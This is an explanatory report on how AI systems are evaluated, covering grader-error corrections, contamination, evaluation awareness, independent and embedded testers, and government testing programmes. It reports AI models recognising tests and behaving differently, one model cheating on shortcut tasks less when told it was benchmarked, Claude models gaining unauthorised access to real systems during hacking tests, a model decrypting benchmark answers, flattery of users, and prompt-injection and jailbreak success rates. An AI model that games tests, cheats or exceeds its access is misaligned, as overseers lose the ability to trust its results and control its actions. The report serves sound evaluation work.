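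log[*p*ᵢⱼ ÷ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ)] = *a*ⱼ + *b*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that system *j* answers question *i* correctly, *a*ⱼ is the system's ability, and *b*ᵢ is how easy the question is. The analyst treats each *b*ᵢ as a draw from a normal distribution, estimates the distribution's spread, and averages *p*ᵢⱼ over the distribution to get generalized accuracy.

The team tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The mixed models gave similar accuracy estimates to simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a ranking on one set of questions might not hold on a new set.

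The analysis also separates inconsistency from difficulty. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, reading small tables and judging whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table task, but the models were less consistent on the argument task when a question was repeated.

These benchmarks measure capability, but the method would work just as well on reworded requests. It is less suited to attacks, because it assumes the test items resemble a random draw from a wider set, and attackers don't choose at random. The narrower intervals also depend on the statistical model fitting the data, which the analyst has to check.

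### When the grader makes mistakes

Suppose an attack truly succeeds on 5% of attempts. The grader catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 4% of the failures as successes. In 1,000 attempts there are 50 successes, of which the grader catches 45, and 950 failures, of which it flags 38. It therefore reports 83 successes, a success rate of 8.3%, and almost half of them are false alarms.

If the tester knows the grader's error rates, a little algebra recovers the true figure:

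true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

(8.3% − 4%) ÷ (90% − 4%) = 5%

The formula dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders and adds a confidence interval. The tester estimates the grader's error rates from a calibration sample, a set of replies that people have also labelled, so the interval has to account for uncertainty in both that sample and the test.

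This uncertainty can be large. With 1,000 attempts and a calibration sample of 200 successes and 200 failures, the variance formula used by Lee and colleagues gives an estimate of 5%, plus or minus about 3.6 percentage points. Most of that margin comes from the 200 labelled failures, because the false-alarm rate applies to the 95% of attempts that fail. Labelling 2,000 failures instead would cut the margin to about 2.2 points, while labelling more successes would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot sample, then deciding how many successes and failures to label.

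The correction assumes that the human labels are right and that the grader's error rates are the same in the calibration sample and the test. It still works if the share of successful attacks changes, but not if the grader's error rate on a given kind of reply changes. Suppose the phone company tests a second assistant with the same true rate of 5%, but its refusals are wordy and the grader wrongly counts 6% of them as successful attacks. The grader then reports a rate of 10.2%. Correcting this with the first assistant's error rates gives 7.2%, which makes the second assistant look about 44% more vulnerable than the first.

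A grader that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks actually succeed half the time against each system, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. It reports success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes a different mix of errors on each. They also cite a jailbreak study in which changing the grader reversed a ranking. A rule-based grader put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

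*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when testers calibrate a grader on one model and reuse its error rates for another. The correction divides by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, known as Youden's *J*, so a mismatch in error rates has a larger effect when *J* is small. In the phone company's example, *J* is 0.86, and a two-point mismatch in the false-alarm rate shifts the corrected rate by 2.2 points. With a weak grader whose *J* was 0.2, the same mismatch would shift it by 9.5 points.

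This happened with real data when Fiedler compared two small models on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. One grader had a *J* of 0.09 on the first model's answers and 0.38 on the second's. A comparison using shared calibration ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence. Fiedler advises testers to report *J* for each model, with its uncertainty, before they trust a corrected comparison. Shared calibration then saves much less labelling work, because checking whether the error rates match requires human labels for every model.

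Automated graders are especially inaccurate on replies to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated safety graders with 6,642 human labels, covering four models and five ways of attacking them. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the graders were on average slightly better than chance. Their accuracy varied with the combination of model and attack. Graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously on a wrong answer, so combining several does not reliably fix the problem. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for grading errors. That attack generates up to 10,000 variants of a request, which gives the grader many chances to label a harmless reply as harmful.

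The near-chance result applies only to difficult cases, because people labelled only replies that another automated grader had already marked as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals. The study therefore shows that a success reported by a grader needs checking, especially after thousands of attempts, but it can't show how many real successes graders miss.

### Test items the model has already seen

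Contamination distorts a comparison when one model has been exposed to more of the test than another. Keeping a test out of the training data is not enough to prevent this if the model can search the web. The answers to BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and code-sharing sites. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the test and decrypted the answers.

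The usual remedy is to keep the test data hidden from developers. In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests volunteered models this way. Under its road map (NIST, 2026), data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit a model and learn how it compares with others under the same metrics. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty and eventually to offer hundreds of tests.

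AITE started with three tests and results from one model, and the first of its four phases admits very few others. The initial tasks listed in NIST's announcement involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST cautioned against using early results to predict performance in all real uses, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. AITE could help with contamination, but its road map doesn't mention attacks or altered inputs, so it can't yet provide robustness scores.

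### Models that recognise a test

Keeping questions hidden doesn't prevent a model from noticing that it is in a test. If it then behaves differently, the test loses external validity: its results no longer carry over to real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among each developer's closed models, the newest did best. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no such ability to nearly the level of American ones within months.

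Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about tests catches only some of the cases in which it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two models. When the institute asked them after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only spontaneous remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

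Recognising a test affects a comparison only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% when it didn't. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the most obviously artificial episodes may also have had the most obvious hazards. In one episode, a model suspected a test, guessed that the tester wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it despite the hazard.

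In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models succeeding less often in the tests. Telling an agent it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true objective raised its score substantially, and giving it a false objective lowered it. The gaps were largest in the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly, so a confusing test may have made those models look less safe than they were.

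*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, cheated in 34% of runs on a task that offered a tempting shortcut. Adding one sentence, which said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut this to 7%. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, but it illustrates how a comparison could mislead. On a wider set of such temptations, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, yet peralice tentatively judged that the two exploit weak graders about equally often elsewhere.

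Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, reports that test awareness appeared to shape one of the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the results. The objection is fair, because readers can't adjust the scores without that estimate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

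No standard correction exists, since the effect may raise a score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Testers can make their set-ups more realistic and compare the results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. The phone company has such records in its refund log, but an outside tester usually has no access to any.

### One protocol or a test for each model?

A standard protocol gives every supplier the same prompts, settings and number of attempts. Nobody can pick the easy cases, other testers can repeat the work, and a drop in score between two versions of a product is easy to spot. These are strong advantages for a buyer with few technical staff.

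Identical prompts don't test every model equally hard. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that questions chosen to reveal one model's awareness of being tested could do little better than chance on another. For most of the models in a validation test, choosing questions separately for each model revealed more awareness than using a fixed set. With a standard set, some models would have ranked as less aware only because the questions were poorly suited to revealing their awareness.

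The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, written for outside evaluators, proposes always using the same scoring criteria and graders, but allowing prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This is sensible, but there is evidence that the same grader can make different errors on different models. Testers should therefore keep the definition of success the same and measure the grader's errors separately for each model.

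Adaptation also gives the tester more freedom, which can bias a comparison. Someone who tries 50 prompts on one model and five on another will probably find more weaknesses in the first. To prevent this, a tester can allow the same hours, queries or money for each model and record the prompts that failed. The International Network also recommends developing prompts on some test items and reporting results only on others. It suggests using roughly two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. Its advice is for capability tests, but a team could develop an attack on some harmful requests and report how well it works on the rest.

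The phone company should prefer a standard set for testing reworded cancellation requests, because its customers won't tailor their phrasing to a supplier's model. Fraudsters will adapt their invoices, so to compare the suppliers' security, the company would do better to hire one team to attack both assistants with the same budget. The result would still depend on the team's skill and on whether its methods suited one model better, so a small difference wouldn't justify paying more for either assistant.

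## How do developers and independent testers work together?

A developer that asks outsiders to test an unreleased model has more to negotiate than the phone company that hires a team to compare two assistants, because the testers may learn trade secrets or find a serious problem shortly before launch. Most of these engagements are voluntary, so the developer largely sets the terms. It chooses a tester, and the two sides agree on a scope. The tester then gets access, runs the tests and drafts a report. The developer responds to the draft, and someone decides what to publish.

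### What the outside test is for

In a 2025 report on its members' practices, the Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessment three functions:

| Function | What the tester does | Example for the phone company's model supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Reruns the developer's tests, reviews their design, or checks the reasoning from results to conclusions | Resend the supplier's doctored invoices with the same settings and grader |
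| Robustness | Examines the same safety claims with methods the tester chooses, including attacks | Invent new attacks on the refund tool |
| Supplementation | Adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks | Have a fraud investigator design realistic invoices for the supplier's own tests |

The forum uses "robustness" to mean that a finding holds up when somebody checks it with independent methods, whereas elsewhere the word describes a property of the AI system. The forum would count an outside team's own test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon as a robustness assessment, although the test measures capability. If the team exactly repeated the developer's jailbreak tests, the forum would call that confirmation, even though those tests measure how well the model resists attack. A developer could therefore announce a successful outside "robustness assessment" of a model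 that no outsider had attacked.

Each function has limits. Rerunning tests to confirm a developer's results can expose coding errors and scores that depend on a small detail of the prompt, but testers need a nearly identical model and the exact original procedure. A reviewer who reads the developer's safety argument can notice when the developer treats a lack of evidence as proof of safety, but can't tell from the documents whether the safeguards work as described. Attacking the model produces concrete evidence of weaknesses, but the result depends heavily on the attackers' skill. The forum suggests that confirmation alone may be enough for models far from dangerous capabilities, with independent methods added as a model approaches them.

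### Choosing the tester, and who pays

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise in testing advanced models and be independent, which rules out those who own shares in the company. It works with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture less clearly meets the independence criterion, since it and Anthropic announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help companies adopt Claude.

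A developer can pay its tester, which helps fund professional staff who are available when the developer needs them. But a firm that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A tester funded by charity avoids that pressure, although charitable funding is unpredictable and the tester may still depend on the developer for other resources. For example, AI companies have given METR access to models and tokens (the units of text for which providers charge), which METR also uses for its own research. A developer could withdraw these resources even if it had never paid the tester.

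Tech Policy Press published a proposal for developers to pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. No tester would then depend on the company whose model it was testing. But the forum's member companies would still provide all the money, so the plan would work better if a separate board chose the testers and developers couldn't reduce their payments after a bad report.

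Evaluators can have social as well as financial ties to developers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and close social connections with the people it assesses, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that others distrust evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk.

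METR has published sharp criticism of Anthropic, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply protect developers it has ties to. Disclosing such ties also lets readers take them into account. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would leave very few testers, because few people have the skills for this work and many of them have worked or socialised with developers' staff. Developers could at least use several testers with different backgrounds and funders, so that the same ties don't affect every result.

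### Which model, with which safeguards, for how long

Testing an early version of a model gives the developer time to fix what the tester finds, but a late change can make the results out of date for the version people will use. The sensible compromise is to do the long investigation early and repeat the most important tests on the release version.

Some evaluators also want to see checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on interviews by the news site TechCrunch, gives the reasoning of Adam Gleave, head of FAR.AI. By comparing checkpoints, evaluators could find when a worrying behaviour first appeared and look at what the training was rewarding at that point. This matters more as models get better at recognising tests.

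Testers also have to choose whether to leave safeguards on. A test with them on measures what an attacker will meet, while a test with them off measures what happens if they fail. Suppose doctored invoices fool the phone company's model into approving refunds 40% of the time, and a separate payment check blocks 95% of those refunds. With the check on, the attack success rate is 2%. From that figure alone, the company couldn't tell that the rate would rise to 40% if somebody switched the check off, for instance during maintenance.

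Testing models without safeguards also carries risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. One evaluation partner had built all the tests. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents but missed the fourth, which came to light while staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR. Testers therefore need to check that a test environment is isolated before they disable safeguards.

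Time affects what a tester can find. A tester with a single afternoon would probably have found the UK AI Security Institute's 10-minute jailbreak but not the one that took more than seven hours. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had had six months. One GPT-4 tester said it had taken two months to discover some dangerous capabilities. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation. Automation helps with repeating known tests but is less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought to test for.

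### Working inside the company

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic started with METR. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes a team of six with company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis.

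OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced pilots with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about whether models try to subvert the training and controls meant to keep them in line:

- whether training gives them an incentive to do so
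- whether tests can bring the behaviour out
- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning

Under a separate agreement, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics said OpenAI had promised more than this. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This is a serious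 restriction because employees often know about tests that went badly and were never documented. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and welcomed the pilot, but judged that it fell short of the pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and they have a process for getting official statements about what they learn informally. But in early December, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The article also reported that Nightingale researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. If Apollo finds no subversion, readers will need to know which records it couldn't search.

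Developers have reason to be careful about what they share, because details of an unreleased model's abilities or a working jailbreak could leak from a tester's laptop. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to show, before they receive such material, that they can protect it. It also recommends sharing only the minimum information the assessment needs. However, the developer usually decides what that minimum is, and a tester looking for unknown problems can't always say in advance which document will matter.

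Testers have also strengthened their own security. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by code name. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and that in May they had tried to reach internal data through an entry point left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. Having testers work on the developer's premises and hardware reduces this risk without limiting what they can read, which is a good argument for embedding them instead of sending them files.

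### From draft to publication

A useful report starts with the purpose of the test and the kind of user it represents. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* points out that results for a typical user may not apply to a malicious one. According to UK AISI's summary of the Canadian position, evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold details that could help an attacker or spoil the test, such as jailbreak methods and datasets on dangerous subjects.

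The developer normally sees a draft. It may correct a misunderstanding, supply missing evidence or fix the problem, and it may also press for softer wording. One way to guard against such pressure is to publish both versions. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR updated its review to cover them. METR (2026) released the original and updated reviews together, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could then see for themselves what had changed. (The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examines the public evidence on how companies respond to evaluations.)

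Publication terms vary a lot, even between the same two organisations:

| Engagement | What the tester could see | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic on misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
| METR's review of Anthropic on automated research, November 2026 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose whether it had, and whether that affected the findings |
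| Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Training, evaluations and internal use, within an agreed scope | Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

A developer's veto over publication does damage even if it is never used, because the public can't tell whether any reviews were suppressed. If outsiders review ten models and the developers suppress the three damning reviews, the public sees only seven favourable ones. The right to redact trade secrets is much less harmful if the tester can say that a redaction took place and whether it affected the conclusion. METR made such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

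### The conditions evaluators ask for

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has proposed a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency. A shared minimum helps small testers in particular, because a developer can easily replace one small organisation that asks for better terms but can't easily replace a whole field that asks for the same terms.

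The three conditions are much less useful separately. A tester with full access but no right to publish is in effect a consultant. If a tester is free to publish but has only a chat window, it can report what the model did but not whether the developer had trained the model on the test. Apollo treats its right to explain the restrictions it works under, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. This right discourages the developer from imposing restrictions it would be embarrassed to defend.

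Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the debate about trusted evaluators starts from the wrong premise. Developers don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. If evaluators with private access announce only their judgement, other researchers can't check it or use it to develop standards. Anthropic defends private access on the grounds that some of the evidence would help malicious actors or reveal commercially sensitive facts, such as how it trains its models.

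Much of this conflict is avoidable in attack tests. A tester can publish the number of attempts and successes, the attackers' budget, the safeguards in use and the grader's error rates while keeping the working attacks private. The conflict is harder to avoid when a tester assesses a model for hidden aims, because the persuasive evidence may be a confidential transcript or a detail of the training process.

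### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and each published its findings in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that operate outside the model for the tests.

OpenAI found that the Claude models followed the operator's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with them. They resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, they declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced errors but made them less useful. Anthropic found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models overall, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter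 users or agree with them too readily.

This was a robustness assessment in the Frontier Model Forum's terms, since each company applied methods the other hadn't chosen. It avoided the usual problem of deadlines because the models were already on sale. The scores are less useful for ranking the two companies' products, because each developer knew how to set up its own models, and may have trained them with its own tests in mind, but had less experience with its rival's models. The companies are also competitors with a shared interest in keeping the exercise polite. Their later agreements with METR and others bring in testers that don't sell models.

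### METR reviews a risk report

Part of Anthropic's case for safety in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic's reasons include that the models probably can't do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that existing controls would probably limit much of the harm. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

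In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

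A simple pass or fail would have hidden the most important finding. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model, even if the safeguards barely change. The withheld examples are also a good reason to let testers see the private version of a report. But the reviewers ran no tests of their own, so their review would not reveal a failure that Anthropic had overlooked or left out of both the public and private versions.

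For a later review, METR had access to far more information. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access contributed.

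### Singapore pairs companies with testers

In 2025, Singapore's government-backed AI Verify Foundation ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that used generative AI in their products or services with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants tested whole applications in real settings, including healthcare and finance, and not just the underlying models.

In the pilot, the context determined which risks were worth testing. Suitable test data was rarely available at the start, so teams had to create it. Teams that checked only the final answer could miss the step at which an application went wrong. For an assistant that pays refunds, for example, they would need to check whether it retrieved the right contract and applied the right rule, as well as whether it paid the right amount. Language models were useful as graders but needed careful design and human checks.

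The pilot shows that this arrangement can work for ordinary businesses, which have no unreleased model to protect and can give testers access to their logs and staff. It didn't produce comparable failure rates across applications, because each pair tested different things. It also can't show that outside testers find more faults than a company's own staff, because no second team tested the same applications without outside testers. Singapore followed the pilot with a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025.

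### An assurance framework tried on two systems

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a more structured way to examine an application. The Carnegie Mellon team borrows the word "assurance" from accounting, where it covers how a company produces its records as well as whether they are accurate. An outside assessor would use four tools:

1. A responsibility matrix lists who should do what at each stage, from the original idea to monitoring after launch.
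2. An interview protocol gives questions for each group, including managers, developers, users and affected communities.
3. A "maturity matrix" rates the process and its results against best practice.
4. A report template sets out the findings and recommended improvements.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a private firm's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, then interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound, usable in different organisations and able to uncover problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need some flexibility in applying it, and that the timing of an assessment matters.

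The evidence is encouraging but thin. The people who designed the framework also carried out both trials, so an outside assessor might find it harder to use. The experts judged how useful it seemed without applying it themselves. Kim and colleagues accept that larger and longer studies are needed, and they don't claim to show that a better process causes better results. The phone company might learn from the interviews that nobody is responsible for retesting when the supplier changes its model, but it couldn't learn from them how often a doctored invoice works.

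### Testers nobody invited

All these engagements depend on an invitation from the developer, which is unlikely to invite its harshest critics. At a workshop described by Stanford HAI, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, objected to a system in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Researchers can test a public model without permission, but they take a legal risk.

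Developers' terms of service often prohibit the behaviour that a safety test requires, such as trying to get past safeguards (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, 2024). A company can suspend the researcher's account, and the researcher may fear a lawsuit under laws against computer hacking or bypassing technical protections. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or close their accounts over good-faith research that follows rules on disclosing flaws. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law on bypassing technical protections. It found that the obstacles came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, which an exemption would not change.

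A researcher's jailbreak attempt looks the same to a developer as a criminal's. If a company never suspended people who said they were doing research, attackers would say the same. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, or that an independent process could review suspensions. Vouching works less well for people outside institutions, who also find flaws, so an appeal process open to everyone would help too.

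The phone company could settle much of this for its own assistant by publishing a page of rules. Under these rules, testers might use dummy accounts and doctored invoices they made themselves, stay away from real customers' data, return any money the assistant paid them, and give the company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In exchange, the company would promise not to sue them or report them for fraud. It would also need its model supplier to agree, because the supplier's terms may forbid the same tests.

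## What do governments test, and what do they require of developers?

Few governments have passed laws on advanced AI models. The American and British testing institutes depend on developers agreeing to share their models, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is a set of promises. The European Union and three American states do have laws, but most of the duties concern plans, reports and incidents. Of these laws, only the EU's AI Act directly requires a system to be robust.

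| Arrangement | Dates | Legal force | Robustness or capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Since August 2024 | Voluntary | Both |
| UK AISI's testing | Since November 2023 | Voluntary | Both |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026; testing framework finalised in August | Voluntary for developers | Capability (hacking) |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines on 31 December | Voluntary | Companies' own controls, covering both |
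| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Binding | Robustness |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Binding | Both |
| EU Code of Practice | Since July 2025 | Voluntary way of complying with the Act | Both |
| California SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Binding | Mostly disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Binding | Mostly disclosure |
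| Illinois SB 315 | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 | Binding | Disclosure and audits |

### CAISI's agreements and published tests

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements that gave CAISI (then the US AI Safety Institute) access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks.

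In January 2025, the centre reported robustness tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used a public benchmark that hides hostile instructions in the emails and files an agent reads. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the best new attack that testers wrote for this agent succeeded 81% of the time.

The centre also repeated its attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The attacks therefore seem to have failed every time on about a fifth of the tasks, which would be useful to know when deciding what to let the agent do.

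CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek covered both capability and robustness. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on knowledge, programming and hacking tasks, then tested how the models responded to attacks. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow hostile instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

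The gap is large, but the models may not account for all of it. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own servers but reached most of the American models through their developers' services, where separate filters might have helped block requests. The comparison is fair for a company choosing between those two ways of using a model, but less fair as a ranking of how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

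The centre has since stopped publishing such reports on how safely particular systems performed. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, members of Congress began asking why in August. The centre still publishes guidance, including its November draft on uplift. That guidance describes how to test a model, but the phone company would rather know how the model it rents performed.

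The article compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards. CAISI cannot set binding standards, and its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been acting director since.

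### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead (Newsday, 2026). The final order calls on the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026) and makes participation voluntary for developers.

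The clearest public account of the testing process is the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). For a developer that takes part, it works roughly like this:

1. A small group of national-security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American systems, decides whether a model reaches the classified threshold. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
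3. The government asks the developer for access to that model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer can then release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, before a wider release.

Accounts of the 30 days differ slightly. The federation counts them back from the release to trusted partners, whereas Newsday describes vetting for up to a month before public release. The difference matters to a developer planning a launch, because early access for partners could add weeks to the wait before public release.

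Anthropic and OpenAI called the order an important step, and Google reacted similarly, according to Fortune (2026). Their support is not very surprising, because the order gives them a single process for dealing with the government and does not penalize them for leaving it.

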